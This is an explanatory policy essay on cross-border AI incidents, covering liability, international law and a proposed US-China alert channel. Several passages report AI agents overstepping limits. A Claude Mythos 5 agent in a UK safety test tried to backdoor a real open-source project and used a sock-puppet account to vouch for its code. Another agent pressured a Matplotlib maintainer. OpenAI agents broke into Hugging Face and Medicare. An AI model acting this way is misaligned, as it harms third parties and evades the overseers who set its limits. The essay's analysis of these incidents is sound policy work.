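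Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, objected that Bessent had presented no technical evidence. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't address the problem of safeguards that users can remove. Two weeks before Bessent spoke, China's Ministry of State Security had published an article that treated the French attacks as a warning and advised strong passwords and less remote access.

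Even if Bessent is right about the refrigerators, the Chinese government may have been unable to stop the attack. If the hackers used a service hosted in China, the developer could have closed their account within minutes and saved the logs. If they used a downloaded copy, there was nothing in China to switch off. The supermarkets could have protected themselves by taking the controllers off the internet.

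### Shared software

Most modern programs contain open-source components, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. Everyone who installs or updates to the next release, in any country, receives the accepted changes.

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into one such project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated company network and retrieve protected data. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of its 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

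In the most serious sequence, one Mythos 5 agent searched the web for anything related to its task and found a software project whose name happened to resemble a word from the exercise. This led it to a second developer, who also had no connection with the test. The agent reasoned that if it planted malicious code in real software, an automatic update might carry the code into the simulated network. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls every step of this reasoning wrong. The agent submitted its code together with a genuine bug fix and used a second account to vouch for the work.

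A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer refused it. According to iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle*, the bystander was a student in Texas who thought he was arguing with a human hacker. The episode had already crossed a border, because a British government laboratory was running an American company's model and a person in the United States had to deal with the result.

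If the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have compromised anyone working on the project's code and anyone who later downloaded its installer. The number of people affected would have depended on how widely the project is used. Matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month, for example, according to one of its volunteer maintainers in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Many of those downloads will be automatic repeats by the same organisations, but the users are spread across the world. The post is about a different AI agent, which had tried to shame the Matplotlib maintainer into accepting its changes.

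Human attackers have also pressured maintainers. One pressured the owner of XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, into making them a trusted maintainer and then added a backdoor, as 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* recounts. An AI agent can apply this pressure through several accounts at once and without getting tired.

The institute's follow-up work suggests that the July behaviour was not a fluke. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic's replays suggest that models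 differ greatly in how often they attack. From one point in the original run, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, against 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). These figures come from a model without its usual cyber filters, in a situation already known to have gone wrong, so they don't show how often it would attack in ordinary use.

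### What one bad update can cost

NotPetya, a deliberate attack that did not involve AI, is the most costly example of harmful code spreading through an update. In June 2017 hackers working for Russia's military took over the update servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Their code wiped the computers it reached and spread by itself to others on the same network. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Odessa office, which was enough for the code to bring down its systems worldwide.

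Andy Greenberg's account in Wired magazine, *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), includes these losses:

| Company | Based in | Loss (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Merck, medicines | United States | 870 |
| FedEx, mainly through its Dutch subsidiary TNT Express | United States | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain, building materials | France | 384 |
| Maersk, shipping | Denmark | 300 |
| Mondelez, food | United States | 188 |
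| Reckitt Benckiser, household goods | United Kingdom | 129 |

These six companies, none of them Ukrainian, lost about $2.3 billion between them, and the White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya was designed to destroy and to spread. The agent in the British test was trying to access one machine that it had wrongly identified as reachable, so its code would probably have done much less damage. But examining the accounting program would not have shown how much damage could come through it, and a government judging how serious a tampered component is would face the same difficulty.

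The best time to stop this kind of harm is before the release, and the maintainer is the person who can do it. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agent's attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News. Stopping the agent would not have removed its code from the computers of people who had already installed it. GitHub, the American site that hosts the project, could have taken down the bad version, but each user would still have had to find and delete their own copy.

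Even an hour would have been too long with NotPetya. Greenberg reports that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached. It published its report a week after the alert. AISI has since tightened its controls and now argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

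### Data that reaches a foreign developer

Anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust the company about where their text goes. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers thought Kimi was answering. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

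Moonshot's service bypassed Kimi, and Anthropic accuses the company of doing this partly to collect Claude's answers as training material. Calling the case an AI incident is a stretch, because no AI system malfunctioned or sent the data on its own. But the customers' exposure was the same as if a faulty agent had uploaded their files to an American company.

Some of the material was very sensitive. One user, who Anthropic judges was probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a single person. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

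Anthropic found that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had forwarded requests in a similar way. One person affected was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database to both DeepSeek and Anthropic, an American company.

The phone maker Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations and later ran them through Claude. The conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many had come through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic has no indication that they included Americans' data.

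Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and CTV News reports that it has lobbied the US government against cheaper Chinese models. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) therefore presents the forwarding as an allegation. Anthropic received the requests, so it is well placed to know what they contained, but its identification of the people behind them is less certain. There is no public evidence that anyone used the exposed passwords. Still, Anthropic says it shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate, so Chinese officials would have to assume that American agencies could have learned about the surveillance records.

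Moonshot could have ended the forwarding immediately by changing how its service handled requests. Anthropic could block the accounts, but that works poorly against a company with thousands of them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Customers could have avoided the problem by running an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

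Once the data has arrived, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back, but password owners can make their passwords useless to others in minutes by changing them. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot ever told its customers, and the engineer whose requests exposed the Chinese companies' credentials could not have known that they had gone to Claude.

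## Who pays when the developer is in another country

A company harmed by a foreign AI system usually pays for the damage itself, at least at first. In the earlier example, a Chilean hospital group's booking system failed when a Californian company's agent copied its records. The hospital group has no contract with the developer, and no international fund covers such losses. To recover them, it would have to find the cause, persuade a court to take the case, establish which country's law applies, prove that the developer was at fault and collect the award, and it could fail at any step.

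### Suing a foreign developer

Some victims never learn that they have a claim. When Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems during tests, two of the three did not know until Anthropic called them, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026 that Services Australia might not have discovered the Medicare intrusion without OpenAI's email.

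A victim that does notice will need the developer's logs. American courts can order a company to hand over evidence for a lawsuit abroad, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without government approval. A lawsuit against a Chinese developer could therefore depend on that approval.

The hospital could sue in Chile or in California. A Californian court has power over a Californian company, but it can decline a case it thinks belongs in another country. In 1994 a helicopter made by the Californian company Robinson crashed into the Yangtze River. Two Chinese companies sued Robinson in Los Angeles, but Robinson persuaded the court that the case belonged in China. A Chinese court awarded the companies about $6.5 million in 2004, and a US federal court agreed to enforce the award in 2009, 15 years after the crash. The case shows that foreign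 victims can win, although these two companies knew from the start who had built the helicopter.

Courts often apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that countries also differ in how they set compensation, so victims of the same incident could receive different amounts depending on the country. The hospital's losses would be mostly financial, and courts in many English-speaking countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes financial loss without injury or property damage.

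If the hospital won in Chile but the developer had no property there, the hospital would need an American court to enforce the judgment. This is less of a problem with the largest AI companies, which have offices and customers in many countries, than with a small developer that only publishes open-weight models.

Victims will often find it easier to sue somebody closer than a foreign developer. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) mentions, as possible defendants, the company that deployed the agent and even the company the agent broke into. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. The local firm may have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor fix.

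Insurance can cover some of the loss, but the insurer may want to know whether the event was an accident. After Russia's NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, Merck's insurers refused to pay a $1.4 billion claim, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. An insurer could make the same argument against a company that cannot tell whether a runaway AI agent or a foreign military caused its loss.

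### Proving fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes him and several other American lawyers, who mostly think a civil claim is more likely to succeed than a prosecution.

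The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. Minnesota Lawyer reports that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a person directing it. In August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts, but those agents were working for human users.

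The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks the act could cover rogue agents. It cites the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. A court upheld his conviction even though he gave the program no instructions after releasing it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI believed its hacking test was sealed off from the internet.

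To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm, but doesn't have to prove intent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The Hugging Face case would be a good test, since OpenAI's report describes warnings that its staff missed, but Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being.

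Some lawyers want developers to be liable without proof of fault. The Mondaq article proposes treating frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that American courts have traditionally used for work such as blasting. Anyone who carries out such an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts weigh six considerations, including whether the activity is uncommon and whether care could remove the risk. These two could count against victims of AI agents. Agents are becoming very common, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says a developer can prevent these break-ins simply by disconnecting the test computer from the internet. If he is right, that weakens a victim's claim of abnormal danger but strengthens a claim for negligence.

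Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes to the law so that AI companies are liable for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

### Why a developer may skip a worthwhile precaution

These obstacles matter even before an accident, because a developer that expects to pay for little of the harm has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million of harm on average, so it is well worth buying. But if nine tenths of the harm would fall abroad, on people who could not get compensation, the developer's own country gets only $1 million of that benefit. Even if the developer had to compensate every victim at home, it would be spending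 $2 million to save $1 million, so it would not buy the precaution. A home government that counted only domestic harm would have no reason to require it either.

Partly compensating foreign victims would be enough to change this. If they recover a share *r* of their losses, the developer saves an average of 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*r*) million dollars by taking the precaution. This reaches $2 million when *r* is one ninth, or about 11%.

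But even that is hard to reach when a victim has to succeed at five steps. The table assumes that each step has the same chance of success, whatever happened at the others, and that a victim who succeeds at all five recovers everything.

| Chance of success at each step | Share of foreign losses recovered | Developer's average saving | Worth $2 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3% | $1.3 million | No |
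| 2 in 3 | 13% | $2.2 million | Yes |
| 9 in 10 | 59% | $6.3 million | Yes |

The model leaves out legal costs, which would make claims even less attractive. It also leaves out developers' other reasons to be careful, such as concern about their reputation, their customers and future regulation. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age, and no foreign court had ordered it to. But it began that search only after the Hugging Face break-in, and other developers may have less to lose from bad publicity.

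Two countries in this position could both gain from an agreement. Suppose each has a developer like the one in the example, and all the foreign harm each developer causes falls on the other country. If both developers take the precaution, each country spends $2 million and avoids an average of $10 million in harm, of which $9 million would have come from the other country's developer. If only one developer takes it, that developer's country spends $2 million and avoids an average of only $1 million in harm to itself. So each government has a reason to make its own developer take the precaution, as long as it can trust the other to do the same.

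### What governments owe each other

Under international law, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if it directed or controlled that conduct. Otherwise it is responsible only for its own failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm, a duty lawyers call due diligence. A state that made a reasonable effort has met this duty even if the harm happened.

In the classic case, Trail Smelter, fumes from a privately owned metal smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state in the 1920s and 1930s. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid the United States $428,000 in all. In 1941 the tribunal declared that no country may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. This is the origin of the "no-harm" principle. The case resembles an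 AI accident in that a private company caused the damage without meaning to. It differs in that the source of the fumes was obvious and they had been crossing the border for years.

The Corfu Channel case began in 1946, when two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them because it kept a close watch on the channel, and that it had a duty to warn the ships. The court said a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. But it also said that controlling a territory doesn't prove knowledge of everything that happens there. Albania did not settle the compensation award until the 1990s.

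In 2015 a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adapted this idea for computer networks. They recommended a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" that rely on information technology. Only states and international organisations can commit an internationally wrongful act, so on a literal reading the norm doesn't cover a private company's accident. Many lawyers read it more broadly, to include anything that would be unlawful if a state had done it.

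Governments disagree about whether the voluntary norm reflects a binding duty. Germany and the Netherlands say it does. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence in what states do and say to support a general obligation of due diligence, and Britain has expressed similar doubts about such an obligation in cyberspace. Legal scholars tend to be more willing than governments to recognize a duty. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, states "arguably" must try to prevent or reduce harm by AI agents to foreign companies and individuals, including harm from a malfunction.

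*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from human rights law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on their territory. The court was dealing with environmental damage, but the paper argues that the principle covers any threat to life, including from AI. That duty might apply if an agent disabled a hospital's emergency equipment, but it wouldn't help a company that had lost files or money. The United States has also never ratified the convention that the court enforces.

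In the Medicare case, Australia would have had a weak claim against the United States under any of these rules. The damage was minor, and OpenAI did not discover the intrusion for 54 days, so American officials could hardly have known about it while it was happening. A claim would be stronger if the developer's home government had been warned that a particular agent was still causing harm and did nothing. The emphasis on knowledge may also make it easier for a government to deny responsibility if it avoids asking its developers questions. After the publicity of 2026, though, neither the American nor the Chinese government could plausibly say it was unaware of the general risk.

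Even a strong claim might never reach a judge. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in advance. Affected governments would have to rely on negotiation.

### Liability schemes in other fields

Governments have agreed in advance on compensation for harm from some other dangerous activities. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* compares several of these schemes and examines how far they would suit AI.

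The most developed scheme covers nuclear accidents. The operator of a reactor pays whether or not it was at fault. Under a rule called "channelling", victims claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims therefore do not have to prove negligence or work out which of many companies to sue, two of the worst problems in an AI case. The Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, then €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together.

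A reactor has one operator and a fixed address, whereas one company may develop an AI model, another may host it and thousands more may use it. Channelling liability to the users could ruin a small company in a poor country. Channelling it to the developer would make the developer of an open-weight model pay for harm caused by strangers' changes. But these problems hardly apply to the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, where OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their tasks. Governments could start with strict liability for a developer's internal tests, where it is obvious who should pay.

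Getting countries to join is a bigger difficulty. Until the late 1980s the Paris Convention and its UN counterpart, the Vienna Convention, operated separately, so victims in a country that belonged to one had no automatic claim over a nuclear accident in a country that belonged to the other. China has joined neither. An AI convention without the United States and China would leave out most of the major developers.

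Vaccine injury schemes go further and remove the need to sue. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and its partners ran a fund that paid people for serious vaccine injuries regardless of who was at fault. It worked even in war zones and countries with weak courts, and manufacturers could supply those countries without fearing lawsuits in each. A similar fund for AI could help individuals and small businesses abroad, although claimants would still have to show that an AI system caused their loss. The objection to using public money is that taxpayers would cover the losses while AI companies kept the profits, whereas governments had a reason to share the cost of vaccines, which protected everyone. Financing the fund through a levy on developers would avoid this problem.

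Climate damage builds up slowly and has many causes, so governments argue about who owes what and put off acting. Some AI harms, such as a gradual decline in the reliability of public information, may be similar. Oil spills are a better model for a computer break-in, because they are sudden and their victims are easy to identify. Under international conventions, the shipowner pays for a spill without proof of fault, up to a limit, and a fund financed by oil importers covers much of the rest.

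Private insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, already sell policies for some AI errors. These policies work best where losses are limited and easy to predict, which is not yet true of losses caused by rogue agents.

### Australia's legal response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "legal consequences" when he announced the Medicare intrusion in September, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. By early December, Australia had neither charged OpenAI nor announced a civil claim.

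The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened a criminal investigation and saw no need for further action "at this stage", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The lack of a report is an odd reason not to act, since the victim was a government agency that could have made one. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not broken the law.

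A prosecution would probably have been difficult. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that the relevant offence would be accessing or changing restricted data without authorisation. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't have intent in law, so prosecutors would have to prove what the company itself intended or knew, even though nobody there had directed the agent to act as it did.

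On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the incident, but it did not publish the review. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the offence would apply to a company that develops a harmful model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. Since 2024, Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials.

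The government also plans to require incident reporting and create an AI safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties". Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that it intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The government is still studying whether to create the criminal offence, and Albanese would not say whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws.

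Australia would have some leverage to make a large American company pay. OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in planned Australian data centres that still needed government clearance in September, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A developer with no business in the country would have less to lose by ignoring a fine. The US government might also object to a fine, as it has to Australia's other rules for technology companies.

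A fine can change a company's decision without threatening its survival, although Walsh thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to work and wants the people who run them to face criminal liability. In the example of the $2 million precaution, a fine of $100 million per accident would close the gap if the company were certain to pay it. If the company expected to pay only one time in ten, the fine would have to be $1 billion.

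## Why each government wants to know about incidents at the other's companies

An early warning can limit the harm a foreign AI system does, whereas compensation can take years, if it comes at all. Services Australia could have fixed its Medicare portal in August if OpenAI had written to it then. The United States and China have another reason to want warnings about each other's companies, because each suspects the other might break into its computers on purpose. Both also have reasons not to disclose failures at home.

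### What officials and scholars have said

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side of the AI talks with China, and his reasons for them have shifted. In May 2026 he wanted to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Anthropic's Mythos had recently exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. By October he was also talking about uncontrolled agents, as Brown (2026) reported in Axios's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. Each government can guard its own companies' models against terrorists without telling the other, but once an agent has broken into a computer abroad, the people who need to act are in another country.

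Bessent first described the proposed "notification mechanism" to reporters on 20 September. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026). In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, he said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the notices would be prompt and would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. Another aim is to let both governments respond before a problem spreads around the world, according to the Egyptian news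 site Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة*.

Chinese officials have said less about why they want a channel. In July President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems, in a speech that Xiao (2026) describes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In September he told President Trump that their countries could exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and work together to prevent misuse, according to a Xinhua report that Sada El-Balad cites. Xi did not explain in either statement what China would do with news of an accident at an American company. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in early September that China had not yet published a clear agenda for the talks, so the United States was shaping much of the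 agenda.

The Xinhua article *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) covered Bessent's November speech and repeated his two aims. It did not mention the alert channel or his warning that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Chinese scholars have made a more detailed case. Xiao argues that when two governments distrust each other, either could mistake a technical failure for a hostile act and retaliate. Sun Chenghao, of the same centre, told The Straits Times (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that the two sides need only accept that both are vulnerable to set up a channel, even if they don't trust each other. Named contacts and agreed procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Neither scholar speaks for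 the Chinese government, but their argument closely matches Bessent's point about misunderstandings.

The two sides disagree about why China is willing to talk. Bessent said in May that there would be no discussions if China were ahead in AI. Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua centre, thinks China has become more restrained because it now sees itself as an equal and worries less about American attempts to hold it back, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Both explanations reflect well on the speaker's own country, but the case for exchanging warnings doesn't depend on either.

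### Acting while a fix still helps

A warning becomes less useful each day it is delayed. Suppose a rogue agent has collected passwords from 200 companies abroad and left them where others can find them, and that each day someone misuses 1% of the passwords not yet misused. If the companies are warned within two days and change their passwords, about 4 of them suffer a second break-in. If they are warned after 84 days, the delay in the Medicare case, about 114 do.

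Before the September talks, the United States proposed that AI companies in both countries share information that would help stop attacks before they spread, according to The Next Web, which cites Reuters. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial channel between the two countries, has suggested going further and monitoring agents' activity in real time. This would be faster than waiting for a notice, but it could also show each government what the other's companies were using their agents for, which neither government is likely to want.

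China has already needed a warning from an American company. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi model, forwarded customers' requests to Claude, which gave Anthropic sensitive Chinese data, including working passwords for several major Chinese companies. Bessent told Axios that the incident had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology", Brown reports. A private notice through the Chinese government might have reached those companies without making the leak public.

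Some Chinese leaders may not feel much urgency. American delegates recently warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites in China, according to a Nikkei report cited by The Next Web. One person familiar with the talks found the leadership "overly confident" in it. The firewall might hinder an agent working from an American server, but it would not stop one running on a server inside China, and Chinese developers supply plenty of models that could run there.

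### Faults that several models may share

News of an accident can also help a country that the accident did not affect. Developers in both countries train agents by scoring their attempts, so a Chinese company that read how OpenAI's training had rewarded workarounds could search its own records for the same problem. After the Mythos 5 incident, the UK AI Security Institute found that different companies' models share such faults.

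Governments don't need this information within hours, and a careful explanation a month later is more useful for this purpose than a hurried first notice, which may name the wrong cause. Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly and compare ways of testing models, classifying risks and reporting incidents. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest something similar, perhaps with a promise to get in touch between meetings about anything urgent. They argue that neither side should have to make a concession in return for information, because each benefits from safer models whatever the other does.

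Sharing some kinds of information can make both countries safer. If a Chinese developer learned how to stop its agents from breaking into hospitals, Americans would be safer too. But an explanation of a failure can also help a competitor build a better model. Competitors want their own agents to have the persistence and teamwork that made OpenAI's research prototype dangerous.

### Telling an accident from an attack

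A government that discovers an intrusion has to start by guessing who was behind it and why, as Hugging Face's investigators did. A notice from the other government can improve that guess. Once the two governments have a channel for such notices, not receiving one can improve it too.

Suppose the affected government finds an intrusion from the other country and thinks there is a 20% chance that it was deliberate. Of 100 such intrusions, 20 would be attacks and 80 would be accidents. Suppose also that after 70% of accidents, the home government promptly sends a notice admitting that an agent from its country was responsible and calling the event an accident. After 20% of attacks, it sends the same notice as a cover story.

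The affected government would then receive 60 notices, of which 56 are true and 4 are false. An intrusion that comes with a notice has a 4 in 60 chance, or about 7%, of being an attack. Of the 40 intrusions without a notice, 16 are attacks, so the chance rises to 40%. Without a channel, no intrusion would come with a notice, and the estimate would stay at 20%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the starting chance of an attack, *t* the share of accidents that lead to a notice and *f* the share of attacks that do, the chance of an attack after a notice is *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*t*). For silence, 1 − *f* replaces *f* and 1 − *t* replaces *t*. All the rates here are invented, and the results depend heavily on them:

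| Accidents followed by a notice | Attacks followed by a false notice | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 7% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| 95% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 70% | 100% | 26% | 0% |

In the 30% case, the home government doesn't hear about most of its own companies' accidents, so it can't warn the other government about them. Silence is then weak evidence of an attack, because it usually follows an accident that officials never knew about. The danger in the 95% case is that the affected government has learned to expect a notice after almost every accident, so when a notice goes astray, an accident looks like an attack. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread for a day and a half, and even a delay that short could be dangerous between two rivals whose channel is normally reliable.

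If attackers always sent false notices, the chance of an attack after a notice would be about 26%, higher than before the notice arrived. Receiving no notice would then mean that the event was an accident, but this wouldn't last, because some attackers would notice and stop sending them. The affected government needs a way to check what it is told. If it could expose three out of four false notices and never rejected a true one, 56 true notices and 5 false ones would pass the check. After a notice passed, the chance of an attack would be about 8%, almost as low as when attackers seldom lied.

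Some details are easy to check, such as the stolen credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared. But a government that had ordered an attack would know those details too, so a match shows only that the sender knows where the intrusion came from. To show that nobody ordered the intrusion, the sender would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as the agent's original instructions and the full record of what it did, ideally examined by outside experts.

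The timing of a notice is also evidence. A spy reading another government's files would lose that access by revealing the intrusion, so a notice sent before the victim has discovered the intrusion is fairly good evidence against espionage. It is weaker evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur may have already done the damage and no longer need access.

### Retaliating against the wrong party

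A wrong guess matters most when a government is considering retaliation. Xiao points out that the government may have little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack. If it believes that retaliating against an innocent country would do three times as much damage as leaving a real attack unanswered, it should retaliate only when the chance of an attack is above 75%. In the table, only silence in the 95% case exceeds that threshold. Under this rule, most accidents would not lead to retaliation even without a channel, but leaders who are angry or under pressure may use a lower threshold.

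A government can also be right that an attack was deliberate and still blame the wrong country. If Iranian hackers used a Chinese model against the French refrigerators, as Bessent says, the Chinese government would want other governments to know that it had no part in the attack. But it could hardly prove this if the hackers had downloaded the model and run it on their own machines.

Agents can unintentionally mislead investigators by working from somebody else's computer, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal. Suppose an American company's agent took over a computer in Shanghai in the same way and used it to break into the network of a bank in Chicago. The bank would see a Chinese IP address, so China would have a strong interest in the American developer discovering its mistake and telling American officials quickly.

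The Straits Times reports that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States later blamed outdated maps, and the Chinese government rejected the explanation. A working phone line would have let the officials talk, but it would not have persuaded China to accept the explanation.

### Reasons to keep quiet

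A useful warning has to say what an agent did and how, which can reveal trade secrets. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose to describe how it had trained an unreleased model, but American companies would be much warier of giving technical details to the Chinese government. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. They expect any such access to remain politically impossible in the United States.

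A warning may also describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. If an AI agent broke into a system through a flaw in widely used software, a full account of the break-in would teach the other government's hackers how to do the same. Both governments have reason to worry about this. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within two days, and American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret for their own use.

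Company lawyers will worry about liability, because a notice that admits to missed warnings would help a victim prove negligence. Governments have a similar problem. A state's responsibility for harm abroad depends partly on what it knew, and a notice would show that it knew by a certain date.

The risk of embarrassment differs between the two countries. OpenAI had to answer to Australia's prime minister and a parliamentary inquiry over an intrusion that did little damage, and other American companies will have noticed that even a minor incident can bring this kind of scrutiny. In China, the government worries that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information, Brown reports, and its spy chief has warned of "cognitive" warfare. If a Chinese model started spreading banned political material, Beijing would probably treat this as a serious incident, but it would be very reluctant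 to tell Washington.

The fear that the other side will use a warning to justify restrictions does the most damage to a channel. Xiao lists several American measures and proposals from 2026, including restrictions on imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment, and possible security reviews of Chinese models. Bessent also floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. China has acted similarly. Its national vulnerability database reported finding a "backdoor" in Claude, and the technology company Alibaba then banned Claude internally.

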